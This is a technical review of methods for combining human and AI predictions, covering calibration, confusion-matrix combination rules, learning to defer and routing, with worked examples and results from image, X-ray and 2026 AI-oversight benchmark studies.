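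At the two hospitals, someone who took the averaged probabilities at face value would expect a mean squared error of 0.148, but the actual error is 0.132. With equal weights, this gap is always half the mean squared disagreement. The usual remedy is to adjust the averages, typically by moving them away from the middle. But the right adjustment for a particular value again depends on joint data, since 0.35 should become 1 in the city and 0 in the country.

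Often the person gives a single answer without stating a probability. Nalisnick and colleagues examined how combining such an answer with a model's full probabilities affects each party's calibration. They assume that the person has well-calibrated probabilities in mind and that the answer behaves like a random draw from them. In their terms, a combined prediction remains calibrated for a party's groups if learning which group a case belongs to would not change the probability further.

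The best possible combination of the person's answer and the model's probabilities provably keeps the model's calibration but generally loses the person's. For example, suppose a doctor mentally sorts patients into two equally common groups, one with a 90% risk of severe disease and one with a 30% risk. The model can't distinguish the groups and predicts 60% for everyone. The doctor answers yes for 90% of the high-risk patients and 30% of the low-risk ones. The best combined prediction is then 75% after a yes and 37.5% after a no. Both predictions are right on average. But among the patients with a combined prediction of 75%, the true rate is 90% in one of the doctor's groups and 30% in the other, because the doctor's yes doesn't reveal which group a patient is in.

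The loss occurs only if the person can give the same answer in both groups, the model doesn't separate the groups, and the groups' outcome rates differ where the model's output is the same. The proof also assumes that the combination gives a different prediction for each different pair of inputs. A doctor who always answered yes for high-risk patients and no for low-risk ones would reveal each patient's group, but this wouldn't work with more groups than answers. Asking for several independent answers would gradually reveal the doctor's probabilities. Asking for the probabilities directly would also work if the doctor could state them accurately, but Nalisnick and colleagues doubt that most people can. If the model were already calibrated for the doctor's groups, nothing would be lost, but there would be little reason to ask the doctor. Routing leaves each party's prediction intact but moves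 the calibration problem to the system that chooses between them.

Losing the doctor's calibration doesn't prevent complementarity. In the example, the combined prediction has a mean squared error of 0.206, compared with 0.24 for the model and 0.30 for the doctor's yes-or-no answers scored as 1 or 0. Nalisnick and colleagues' simulation shows the same pattern of calibration. The average gap between predicted and actual rates was zero across the model's groups, but across the person's groups it was 0.09 when the two parties' evidence overlapped and 0.14 when it was independent. The gap was therefore larger with independent evidence, even though such evidence is better for combining because it gives the person more to contribute.

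A more serious problem arises when a combination rule wrongly treats the person's answer as evidence independent of the model's. Nalisnick and colleagues studied a method by Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers that starts from the model's probability and updates it with the person's answer, using a record of how often the person gives each answer when each outcome is true. Suppose the model correctly estimates from a scan that a case has a 70% chance of being severe. A doctor who answers yes for 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones looks at the same scan and says yes. The method raises the estimate to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 90%. If the doctor saw nothing in the scan that the model hadn't already used, the chance is still 70%, and the method has counted the same evidence twice.

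A better-calibrated model can therefore produce a worse combination. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by combining about 29,000 human classifications of everyday images with a neural network's classifications of the same images. They raised or lowered the network's confidence without changing its answers. The most accurate combination used a version with a calibration error of 0.22, and at least three better-calibrated versions produced less accurate combinations. They then tested skin lesions, combining a network that saw only the image with a simulated person who knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. In that test, the best-calibrated network produced the best combination on accuracy and on both other measures they used.

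## Learning how much weight each answer deserves

Past cases can show how much each answer should count in a disagreement, even if the person gives only an answer and no probability. The best-known method for this is the one that counted the doctor's reading of a scan twice. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021), Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers set it out for questions with any number of possible answers, or classes:

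1. Calibrate the model. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the analyst uses past cases to find a single setting, the temperature, that makes all the network's probabilities more or less extreme.
2. Count how often the person gives each answer when each class is the true one. The resulting table of rates is a *confusion matrix*.
3. For a new case, multiply the model's probability for each class by the rate at which the person gives the present answer when that class is true. Then divide by the total, so that the results add up to 1.

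Suppose a doctor correctly identifies 80% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones. The model gives a patient a 0.6 probability of severe disease, but the doctor says mild. Multiplying each of the model's probabilities by the chance that the doctor would say mild gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for severe disease and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for mild disease, so the combined probability of severe disease is 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27.

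| Model's probability of severe disease | After the doctor says mild | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.27 | −0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | −0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.03 |

The formula and the doctor's record are the same for every patient, but the doctor's influence depends on the model's confidence. The doctor's answer overrides the model's only when the model gives its own answer a probability below 0.8. In one of Kerrigan and colleagues' examples, a person mistook the bear in a distorted photograph for a dog. The network gave "bear" a probability of 0.86, which calibration reduced to 0.78. The combination still chose "bear", with a probability of 0.74.

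### The same rule as a sum

The rule is easier to analyse in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). With two classes, it becomes

combined log-odds = model's log-odds + log(rate of this answer in severe cases / rate of this answer in mild cases)

When the doctor says mild, the last term is log(0.2 / 0.8), or −1.39, whatever the model's output. A probability of 0.6 has log-odds of 0.41, so the sum is −0.98, which converts back to 0.27. A probability of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, so the sum is 0.81, which converts back to 0.69. The doctor's answer shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both cases, but that shift changes a probability near the middle much more than one near 0 or 1.

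The two possible answers can also carry different weights. A cautious doctor might call 95% of severe cases severe, but also 40% of mild ones. An answer of "severe" then adds only 0.86 to the log-odds, while "mild" subtracts 2.48, enough to lower a model's 0.9 probability of a severe case to 0.43. The doctor's overall accuracy would not show this difference.

Kerrigan and colleagues use the rate at which the doctor says mild among all severe patients. An exact calculation would use the rate among severe patients to whom the model gives this same probability. The two rates are equal if, among patients with the same true condition, the doctor's answer is independent of the model's output. This independence assumption lets an analyst build the rule from separate track records for the doctor and the model, and it is why the rule's success doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem.

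If the assumption is false, the doctor's term has the wrong size. In the earlier scan example, the model correctly gave a 70% chance of severe disease and the doctor had seen nothing new, so the term should have been zero. The doctor's yes made the combination too confident, but a no would have done more harm by lowering the 70% to 37% and replacing the better answer with the worse one.

Dependence can also make a disagreement count for too little. Suppose a calibrated model always gives its preferred answer a probability of two-thirds. The doctor is right 90% of the time when the model is right and 60% when it is wrong, which is still 80% overall. When the two agree, the rule assigns their answer a probability of 89%, but it is right only 82% of the time. When they disagree, the rule assigns the doctor's answer 67%, but the doctor is right 75% of the time. If a person tends to make the same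 mistakes as the model, their disagreement deserves more weight than this rule gives it.

With joint data, an analyst can drop the independence assumption and fit the size of each contribution. Logistic regression does this by putting a multiplier on each term of the sum. Kerrigan and colleagues show that their rule is a special case of logistic regression with some multipliers fixed in advance. The fitted multiplier for the doctor who saw nothing new in the scan would be close to zero. But regression has to learn from data the multipliers that the independence assumption would otherwise supply.

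### The noisy-photograph test

Much of the evidence on such rules comes from one data set, ImageNet-16H. To build it, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, took 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of things, such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each at four noise levels. The 145 participants classified 200 pictures each and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. That produced 28,997 human answers, at least six for each of the 4,800 distorted pictures. Five image-recognition networks classified the same pictures, each in four versions with different amounts of training on noisy images.

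Kerrigan and two colleagues, all members of that team, used these pictures to test the confusion-matrix rule. The table gives error rates for one network, VGG-19, with the rule fitted to about 5,000 human answers and tested on others.

| Noise level | Person alone | Network alone | Combined, using only the network's answers | Combined, using its probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
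| 95 | 14.1% | 12.6% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| 110 | 23.0% | 15.5% | 14.1% | 11.6% |
| 125 | 39.8% | 22.1% | 21.9% | 19.6% |

The combination was more accurate than either the person or the network at every noise level, even where the person made nearly twice as many errors as the network. Including the network's probabilities helped most at the higher noise levels. At level 125, combining the two answers without them was barely more accurate than the network alone.

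The person's and the network's answers were only roughly independent once the true class was known. Kerrigan and colleagues measured how much each answer revealed about the other, on a scale where 0 means independence, and the figure rose from 0.12 at the lowest noise level to 0.31 at the highest. The combination's gain over the better party was also smallest at the highest noise level, but the dependence may not be the cause, because the gap in accuracy between the person and the network was widest there.

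The rule also worked on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small, undistorted photographs in ten classes. People got 4.6% of these wrong and one network got 11.3% wrong, but the combination got 3.8% wrong. When Kerrigan and colleagues replaced the person with another network, the combination often failed to beat the better of the two. They suspect this is because networks' predictions are too similar.

### How different the two parties have to be

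Steyvers and colleagues built a Bayesian model that doesn't assume independence. In it, the person and the network each have a hidden score for every possible label, and the score tends to be higher for the correct one. Their scores for a label can be correlated, and the model estimates that correlation from the data. It treats the person's answer as a noisy choice of the label with their highest score, and the confidence rating as a rough reading of that score. To classify a new picture, it calculates which true label best accounts for everything the person and the network reported.

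Steyvers and colleagues compared pairs of one human and one network with pairs of two humans and pairs of two different networks. They counted a mixed pair as complementary only if it beat both other kinds of pair. This test is usually harder than beating both a single person and a single network, since a second opinion of any kind tends to help. Mixed pairs mostly passed the test, especially at high noise, though a person paired with AlexNet, an old and relatively weak network, sometimes did worse than two people.

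Averaged over the five networks, mixed pairs of one person and one network were right on 93.3% of pictures at the lowest noise level and 74.8% at the highest, compared with about 90% and 60% for one person alone. The mixed pairs did well because their two members' scores were less alike. At low noise, the estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

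The model gives an exact trade-off between the correlation and the gap in accuracy. Let s be the strength of a party's signal, meaning how far its score for the correct label tends to stand above its scores for the others, in standard deviations. With ρ for the correlation between the two members of a pair, the squared strength of the pair's combined signal is

- one human and one network: (s_human² + s_network² − 2ρ × s_human × s_network) / (1 − ρ²)
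- two humans: 2 × s_human² / (1 + ρ)
- two networks: 2 × s_network² / (1 + ρ)

The pair with the strongest signal is the most accurate. Across 320 comparisons, Steyvers and colleagues put the correlations at about 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for pairs of humans and 0.71 for pairs of networks. If every party has a signal of 1, the results are 1.50 for the mixed pair, 1.23 for two humans and 1.17 for two networks, so the mixed pair is the most accurate. With these correlations, it stays ahead only if the network's signal is between about 0.79 and 1.39 times the human's. Outside that range, two of the stronger kind are more accurate. If the person is right on 77% of the pictures, the network's accuracy must be between roughly 60% and 95% for the mixed pair to be the best.

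It is easier for a mixed pair to beat the person and the network each working alone. By the same formula, the pair is better than its stronger member unless ρ equals the weaker signal divided by the stronger. When ρ is above that ratio, the best rule gives the weaker party's scores a negative weight. The same limit applies to averaging two numerical predictions. A pair that beats both its members can therefore still be a poor use of a person, if a second network would have helped more.

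### What later work found on the same pictures

The elaborate Bayesian model was unnecessary for accuracy. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a logistic regression that has one multiplier per party. Each party's confidence is multiplied by that number, then added for the label it chose and subtracted for the others. The regression was more accurate than the Bayesian model on the low-noise pictures and took seconds to fit, which was orders of magnitude faster. On the high-noise pictures, adding a person to one or two networks improved accuracy every time.

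More surprisingly, Yáñez and colleagues found that giving every answer the same confidence did not make pairs of a person and a network less accurate. They attribute this to the networks giving high probabilities to nearly everything. Steyvers and colleagues, however, had found that discarding the network's confidence lowered accuracy at the highest noise level from 74.8% to 70.1%, and discarding the person's lowered it to 73.8%. The two analyses also use the probabilities differently, so neither settles how much using confidence improves accuracy on these pictures.

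Confidence did matter when Yáñez and colleagues used BrainBench, a test of telling real neuroscience abstracts from versions with altered results. They combined 503 judgments by 171 neuroscientists on 100 test items with the answers of three Llama 2 language models, which were slightly more accurate than the people. Adding a person improved every team of models, and pairing a model with a person worked better than pairing it with another model. Without the confidence ratings, teams with a person were no longer reliably better.

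The researchers chose models and test items that kept the performance gap between people and models small, since a far better teammate can make complementarity impossible. The result shows that a person who performs slightly worse than a model can still help it. It doesn't show that neuroscientists could still help the best models, because Llama 2 dates from 2023.

Other researchers have used the pictures for different kinds of output. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) produces a short list of labels that should include the right one. At noise level 95, lists based on both the person and the network included the right label 97.6% of the time and averaged 1.43 labels, while the network alone needed 2.27 labels for similar reliability. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) uses estimated confusion matrices to choose which of several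 people to consult. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) combines the original answers with those from a later study, in which people saw a network's list before answering, to learn when showing the list helps.

ImageNet-16H is a convenient but narrow test. The person and the model see the same pixels, so the person lacks the kind of private information a family doctor has. Some studies also make the test easier. *PLACO* (2026) generates human answers at chosen levels of accuracy from the original annotations and combines them with a network that is right on only 43% of the pictures, whereas VGG-19 was right on 78% even at the highest noise level.

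### Weights that depend on the person and the case

A confusion matrix describes a person by how often they mistake one class for another. Jie (2025), in *Learning to Collaborate*, calls this superficial. A colour-blind person, for example, may do badly on particular pictures within a class, which the matrix can't represent. Kerrigan and colleagues also pooled answers from many people, so their matrix mostly described an average participant, though matrices fitted to individuals worked about equally well.

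Jie's alternative is to give each participant, whether a person or an AI system, a *capability vector*, a list of numbers that represents what that participant is good at. A neural network takes in the vectors of all the participants working on a case, along with a numerical summary of the case, and returns a weight for each participant. The method multiplies each participant's scores for the possible answers by that participant's weight, adds up the results for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

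The vectors start as arbitrary numbers. During training, the system compares its combined answer with the true one and adjusts the vectors, the weighting network and usually the case summary to reduce the error, so nobody has to specify the capabilities in advance. If one person is often right about animals, the system can learn to give that person more weight whenever the picture seems to contain an animal. To do this, the system only has to recognise the sort of picture, which can be easier than naming the animal.

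Jie tested this on ten-class photographs with two simulated experts, one who knew only animals and one who knew only vehicles. Accuracy was 81.8% when the weights could not depend on the picture, 93.1% when they could depend on a fixed summary of it, and 97.8% when training could also adjust the summary. In another test, two experts drawn from a pool of ten worked on each picture. Accuracy was 71.3% with learned vectors and 66.0% when the system didn't know which experts it had.

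The advantage was smaller for one AI and one person. The table shows results for simulated people who always recognise a certain number of the ten classes and guess on the rest.

| Classes the person knows | Adaptive weights | One fixed weight | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 97.7% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| 9 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.4% |

The fixed weight in this table applies to the two parties' scores, so the theorem about constant weights on error rates doesn't apply to it. It does nearly as well as the adaptive weights and once does better. However, the fixed-weight figures appear to be calculated from a formula, not measured in tests. The formula assumes that people who don't recognise a picture guess only among the classes they don't know. Someone who knows nine of the ten classes would then always get the tenth right, which explains the perfect score. The simulated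 people in the other columns guessed among all ten classes.

All the people in Jie's experiments were simulated, including those in a test on hate speech. In that test, the adaptive system beat both the person and the model, but it was slightly worse than routing in one of three settings. Simulated experts with sharply defined skills suit this architecture well because their strengths form a clear pattern, and real doctors' strengths may form a much less clear one.

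### How many past cases it takes

Kerrigan and colleagues found that ten labelled cases were enough to fit a useful combination. The calibration error of one network fell from 5.2 to 3.0 percentage points, and using 5,000 cases brought it no lower. Ten cases are too few to fill in a confusion matrix, which has 256 entries for 16 classes, so the method starts by guessing that the person is equally accurate on every class and about as accurate as the network was on its training data. It then revises the guess as answers come in. Without that guess, ten cases would reveal little, because an accuracy estimate from ten cases has a standard error of about 13 percentage points for a person who is right 80% of the time.

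Rules with more parameters to fit need more labelled cases. Kerrigan and colleagues found that full logistic regression could beat the confusion-matrix rule on ImageNet-16H, but only with several hundred labelled cases. On CIFAR-10H, logistic regression remained worse.

Systems that learn a separate pattern for every person can need far more labelled cases. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) compared their method with trained routing systems that used 50,000 labelled cases per expert on everyday photographs and 8,000 on images of skin lesions. Their method used 1,500 for the photographs and 840 for the skin images. It uses only a table of each expert's past answers to find who best distinguishes the labels that the model can't separate. Its accuracy was competitive on the photographs, and on the skin images it beat all the trained systems with two of the three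 networks tested.

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, used as few as 20 answers per expert, two for each of ten classes. From these, their system predicts which of thousands of other pictures the expert will get right, and it trains on those predictions. But their ten simulated experts were always right on eight of the classes and always wrong on the other two, so one answer per class would reveal everything about them. It would take many more answers to learn the strengths of people who are right 70% of the time on one class and 85% on another.

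Estimating how each doctor compares with the model on each type of case takes a lot of data. Suppose that on one case type, only the doctor is right in 20% of cases and only the model is right in 10%. After roughly 116 cases of that type, the doctor's expected lead of 10 percentage points is twice its standard error, which is modest evidence that the doctor is better. For 20 doctors and 10 case types, that comes to about 23,000 cases. In ImageNet-16H, each participant saw only about three pictures for each combination of class and noise level, so Steyvers and colleagues used one set of human parameters for everybody. A hospital could do the same, or it could start every doctor at the group's average and gradually adjust from there.

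Each of those cases needs a true outcome as well as a human answer, which makes the data expensive, as *Who Should Predict?* (2023) points out. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of human answers needed by choosing which cases to ask people about. One version of Kerrigan and colleagues' method needs no true outcomes. It alternates between estimating the true classes from both parties' answers and re-estimating the parties' reliability from those classes. This version needs more human answers and relies heavily on independence, because when both parties make the same mistake, it counts their agreement as evidence that both were right, and only joint data can expose such shared errors.

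Adaptive weights are useful only if something the system can observe predicts whose judgment is better, no matter how much data it has. Kerrigan and colleagues' rule uses the model's probability. The signals in the BrainBench test included the person's stated confidence, and Jie's system uses the picture and the expert's identity. If a doctor does better with patients they have known for years, the system needs a record of how long they have known each patient. Otherwise it can only give the doctor's answers the weight that suits them on average across familiar and new patients.

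The pattern also has to last, but doctors gain experience, the mix of patients changes and companies update their models. The confusion-matrix rule handles an updated model fairly well if doctors answer before seeing its output, because their matrix stays valid and only the model's calibration needs refitting. Regression multipliers and capability vectors depend on how the doctors' and the model's errors are related, so an update can make them wrong even if the doctors haven't changed. If changes are gradual, a system can keep adjusting its rule as outcomes arrive. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* tests this approach as pictures become noisier and as people change how they answer.

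## Sending each case to the human or the AI

Kerrigan and colleagues' rule weighs an answer the doctor has already given. In routing, the adaptive weight can only be 0 or 1, and the program that assigns the cases, called the *router*, has to predict how good the doctor's answer will be.

### The optimal rule and how to train a router

When every decision is simply right or wrong, the routing rule with the fewest expected errors is

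send the case to the human if P(human is right) > P(model is right)

where both probabilities are for this particular case, given everything the router can observe about it. If the doctor has an 85% chance of being right about a patient and the model has a 70% chance, sending the patient to the doctor halves the risk of an error, from 30% to 15%. Nalisnick and colleagues credit this rule to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), and the general approach, known as *learning to defer*, to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018).

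The model's chance of being right is the highest probability it gives to any answer, if the model is well calibrated. The doctor's chance has to come from joint data. One way to get it is this:

1. Take past cases with the doctor's answer and the true outcome, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Train a second model to predict that mark from the data on the case.
3. For a new case, compare the prediction with the first model's confidence, and send the case to whichever party has the higher number.

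Most implementations use one neural network both to answer cases and to decide which ones to hand to the human. For a question with K possible answers, the network has K + 1 outputs, one for each answer and one for handing the case to the human. Training can't directly minimise the number of wrong decisions, because that number changes in jumps while the network's settings change smoothly. Much of the research has therefore gone into finding smoother losses to minimise instead. A router that needs far less computation learns only a cut-off, and sends a case to the human whenever the model's confidence falls below it.

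### What a router has to detect

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer for each of 200 patients, 100 older and 100 younger, and is right about 80 in each group. The doctor would be right about 90 of the older patients and 60 of the younger ones. A router that separates the age groups sends the older patients to the doctor and the younger ones to the model, and gets 170 right. A router that treats them as one group estimates the doctor's accuracy at 75%. That estimate is calibrated across all 200 patients, but it is below the model's 80%, so the router sends everyone to the model and gets 160 right.

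Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, in general, a router with calibrated estimates of the human's accuracy makes the fewest possible errors exactly when its groups are fine enough to separate the cases the human should decide from all the others. In the example, the router only has to estimate correctly whether the doctor's accuracy is above or below 80% in each age group. Because the accuracy the doctor has to beat depends on the model's output, Nalisnick and colleagues also recommend giving the router that output as an input, which most implementations don't do.

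This requirement becomes harder to meet as the doctor's expertise becomes more specialised. A doctor who is better than the model on a dozen unusual illnesses, scattered among hundreds of ordinary ones, helps only if the router can recognise those illnesses. In the extreme case, the router would need so much of the doctor's knowledge that the hospital would hardly need the doctor.

No amount of training will teach the router to always pick the better party if that choice depends on information that only the doctor has. Suppose half the patients are people the doctor has known for years and half are strangers. The doctor is right about 95% of the first group and 65% of the second, and the model is right about 85% of each. If the router has no record of which patients the doctor knows, it can use only the doctor's overall accuracy of 80%. It therefore sends every patient to the model and gets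 85% right, whereas sending the familiar patients to the doctor would get 90% right. This loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes which party is better.

Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining the two answers is more natural when the human has a lot of private information, because the human's answer reflects some of it. I would add a restriction for yes-or-no decisions scored on accuracy, which I state here for patients who look identical to the system. A combination rule must output either yes or no for each of the doctor's two possible answers.

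A combining rule that gives the same output whether the doctor answers yes or no is ignoring the doctor, and one that repeats the doctor's answer is following the doctor. A router can do either without seeing the answer first. The only other option, reversing the doctor's answer, helps only if the doctor is usually wrong. A bare yes or no therefore improves a probability estimate but can't recover the missing 5 points. The combination could recover them if the doctor also reported being sure about familiar patients and unsure about strangers.

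Another remedy is to collect the hidden information, at least for cases where the choice between the human and the AI is close. Nalisnick and colleagues see a dilemma, because a hospital that can give the information to the router can also give it to the model, which may leave the doctor with nothing to add. But the router often needs much less information than the doctor has. For example, a record of how long the doctor has known each patient shows whose judgment to prefer but contains almost nothing about the diagnosis.

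### Groups of patients that the models cannot tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, start from the models' limits, so they don't have to describe what the human knows. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a set of models that could realistically do the task.
2. Divide the cases into groups within which no model in the set has more than a negligible covariance with the outcome. Inside such a group, the models have nothing left to contribute.
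3. In each group, check whether the human's judgments still covary with the outcome. If they do, predict the outcome from the human's judgment there. If they don't, ignore the human in that group.

They prove that the resulting mean squared error in a group is lower than that of any model in the set by at least four times the squared covariance between the human's judgment and the outcome, apart from a small allowance for groups whose cases the models can tell apart slightly. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients in a group have severe disease, and the doctor says "severe" for 40 of those 50 and for 10 of the others. The covariance is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the guaranteed reduction in error is 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. A model that can't tell these patients apart does best by predicting 50% for all of them, with an error of 0.25. Predicting 80% when the doctor says "severe" and 20% otherwise lowers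 the error by exactly 0.09, to 0.16.

The method can show whether the doctor's private knowledge helps on average in a group that the hospital can identify beforehand. It still treats all the patients in a group alike, whatever the doctor knows about each, so the limit that Nalisnick and colleagues describe remains.

Alur and colleagues tried the method on chest X-rays, using eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. The test set had 500 X-rays. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the truth, and three other radiologists competed with the models. In diagnosing atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well overall. But in one group of 148 patients, 29.6% of the total, all eight models diagnosed a collapsed lung in every patient. The published rates imply these counts for that group:

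| | Correctly diagnosed (of 106 with a collapsed lung) | Correctly cleared (of 42 without) | Right in total (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every model on this group, as measured by a correlation coefficient that is zero for anyone who gives all patients the same answer. In terms of accuracy, sending the group to the first or third radiologist would have produced one more correct answer, and sending it to the second would have produced nine fewer. Using any of the three would also have meant fewer false alarms but more missed cases, which most hospitals would consider a bad trade.

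Hardly any of the information in the radiologists' answers for this group was strong enough to change the best yes-or-no answer, but it is more useful for estimating risk. When the first radiologist saw a collapsed lung, 89 of 113 patients had one, and when the radiologist saw none, 17 of 35 did. Using those two rates instead of a single rate for the whole group lowers the mean squared error from 0.203 to 0.187.

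The results were similar for two of four other conditions, where at least two radiologists did better than the models on a sizeable minority of patients. The sample was too small to tell for the remaining two. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, and a doctor who could also examine the patient might add more.

### Two tests from 2026

In a May 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues tested routing on questions about science, facts, long documents and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. For each question, they used GPT-5-mini's most common answer from 20 attempts and the majority answer from at least three people recruited online. Both the model and the people stated their confidence. The researchers used 40% of the questions to calibrate these confidence ratings and fit the routing cut-offs, then tested the routers on the other 952.

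Shi and colleagues ran a larger test, published in October, on their 3,957 questions about overseeing AI. They paired committees of three people with Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash and tried three rules. One followed the more confident party, one used a cut-off on the model's confidence, and one predicted from both parties' confidence how likely each was to be right. The casewise oracle reached 78.0% accuracy over all the questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The table shows the results on the held-out test questions, for people who had no AI help.

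| Model | Test questions | People alone | Model alone | Best router tried | Casewise oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3,163 | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3,163 | 64.6% | 64.9% | 65.7% | 78.1% |

The gain of 0.4 points with GPT-5-mini amounts to about four questions and is roughly a twentieth of the 8.9 points that perfect selection would have added. The router was also picked from several rules because it had the best test results. Xu and colleagues estimate that they had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, which is barely above the false-positive rate. The routers left 93% to 99% of the questions to the AI.

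Chance alone would not easily produce the gains of about 0.9 points in the larger test, but the gains weren't consistent. With Sonnet, following the more confident party gained 4.6 points on factual questions that people could look up and lost 5.2 points on questions about bias. Shi and colleagues also compared 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing, half of them with people who had received AI help. Even with the best rule chosen afterwards for each combination, the routers averaged 0.3 points below the better party on each task.

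A much simpler router would have done as well. One of the eight tasks was to judge whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it. People answered 84.7% of these questions correctly, and Sonnet 78.3%. Sending all 511 questions to people and everything else to Sonnet would have gained about 1 point overall. That choice benefits from hindsight, but a designer could have made it by looking at past cases of each task.

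More elaborate training didn't solve the problem. For Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model whose internal workings they could inspect, Shi and colleagues trained a router on 794 questions to predict from the question whether the human or the model would do better. On a test of more than 3,100 questions, it sent 95.8% to people and got 13 more right than people alone. Another router was a language model with written instructions about what humans are good at, based on patterns in Xu and colleagues' data. It did no better on average than the AI alone. When the researchers added examples to the instructions, the router changed its choice between human and AI on 20 of 54 logic puzzles, because it described the same puzzles as mechanical work under one version of the instructions and as formal reasoning under the other.

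### Why confidence was a poor guide

A router that relies on the model's confidence works only if that confidence is lower when the model is wrong. This is usually measured by the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68. Recalibration hardly helps, because it changes the confidence values but mostly leaves the answers ranked in the same order.

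A rough calculation shows how much a value of 0.73 can improve accuracy. Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet gets about 653 right and 347 wrong. If the confidence scores follow bell curves, a cut-off that sends people 60% of the wrong answers also sends them about 27% of the right ones, which is 208 wrong answers and 176 right ones. At their average rates, people correct 76 of the wrong answers and change 42 of the right ones to wrong. The net gain is 34 questions, or 3.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the oracle.

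The routers did even worse than that. One likely reason is that questions that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was lowest for its task, it was right on 37.7%, and people were right on only 35.2%, far below their usual 49.9%. Perfect selection would have reached 53.3% on these questions because people got some right that the model got wrong, but low confidence alone didn't identify which ones.

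The other reason is that the models were often confidently wrong. On unsafe instructions to the household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 questions that people got right, so a router based on the model's consistency left all 39 to Sonnet. In Xu and colleagues' data, the AUROC was 0.81 on a set of 191 questions from all the tasks but about 0.5 on the three deception tasks. Mixing tasks can inflate the AUROC, because a signal that is lower on hard tasks can score well even if it doesn't separate right from wrong answers within any task.

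### Lucky guesses and real advantages

The oracle ceiling also overstates how much routing can gain. It counts every question that the human gets right and the model gets wrong as a possible gain, even if the human guessed. Suppose a model is right on 65.3% of a set of yes-or-no questions and the "human" is a coin. The coin is right on half of the model's errors, which puts the oracle at 82.7%. No router could gain anything from the coin, because the coin isn't right more than half of the time on any kind of question.

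The optimal rule gives the realistic ceiling. If the human has a chance h of being right on a case and the model has a chance a, the best router gets the larger of the two. If their luck on that case is independent, the oracle gets 1 − (1 − h)(1 − a), which is higher by

(smaller chance) × (1 − larger chance)

If the human has a 50% chance of being right and the model has an 80% chance, the oracle scores 90% and the best router 80%. The difference is entirely luck, and it disappears only when one of them is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The 78.0% in Shi and colleagues' test includes an unknown amount of this luck, though many of their questions had more than two possible answers, which makes lucky guesses rarer than with a coin flip.

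Asking new people the questions that only the humans got right would help show how much of the humans' success was luck. On yes-or-no questions, the new people would be right about half the time if the first people had been guessing, and should do much better if the first people knew something. Alur and colleagues' covariance test also filters out guesses, because guesses are unrelated to the outcome within a group of cases. They compare the human's results with those for randomly shuffled outcomes to see how much correlation chance alone would produce. Passing the test shows that the human has information about the outcome, but as with the X-rays, that may not be enough to justify sending the group of cases to the human.

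Some of the human advantage in Shi and colleagues' data is clearly real. On one set of robot instructions, people refused 63 that Sonnet accepted and were right about 48 of them, a higher share than guessing would produce. Much of the difference may come from people being more cautious, in which case making Sonnet more cautious might achieve part of the gain without human judgment.

The clearest signal for sending a question to people was the model marking more than one answer as true. In a test of cultural knowledge, Sonnet had to mark each of several proposed answers true or false. When it marked more than one as true, only the people were right on 96 questions and only Sonnet on 23. When it marked exactly one, only Sonnet was right on 133 and only the people on 20. Sending people just the questions with several answers marked true would have gotten 73 more of the 1,227 questions right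 than Sonnet alone, a gain of about 6 points. With Gemini, the same rule would have gained 150 questions. But 93% of these questions had exactly one true answer, so telling the models this might have fixed many of the same errors without involving people.

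## Setting a weight when the AI's accuracy is uncertain

Routers and learned weights need past cases with known outcomes, and a hospital that has just installed a new model has none. A model's outputs are easier to get than the outcomes. A scientist can ask a language model to forecast the results of hundreds of experiments, but has to run the experiments to find out how good the forecasts were. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when it is safe to give the AI some weight in this situation, meaning that doing so can't raise the expected loss above that of the human alone.

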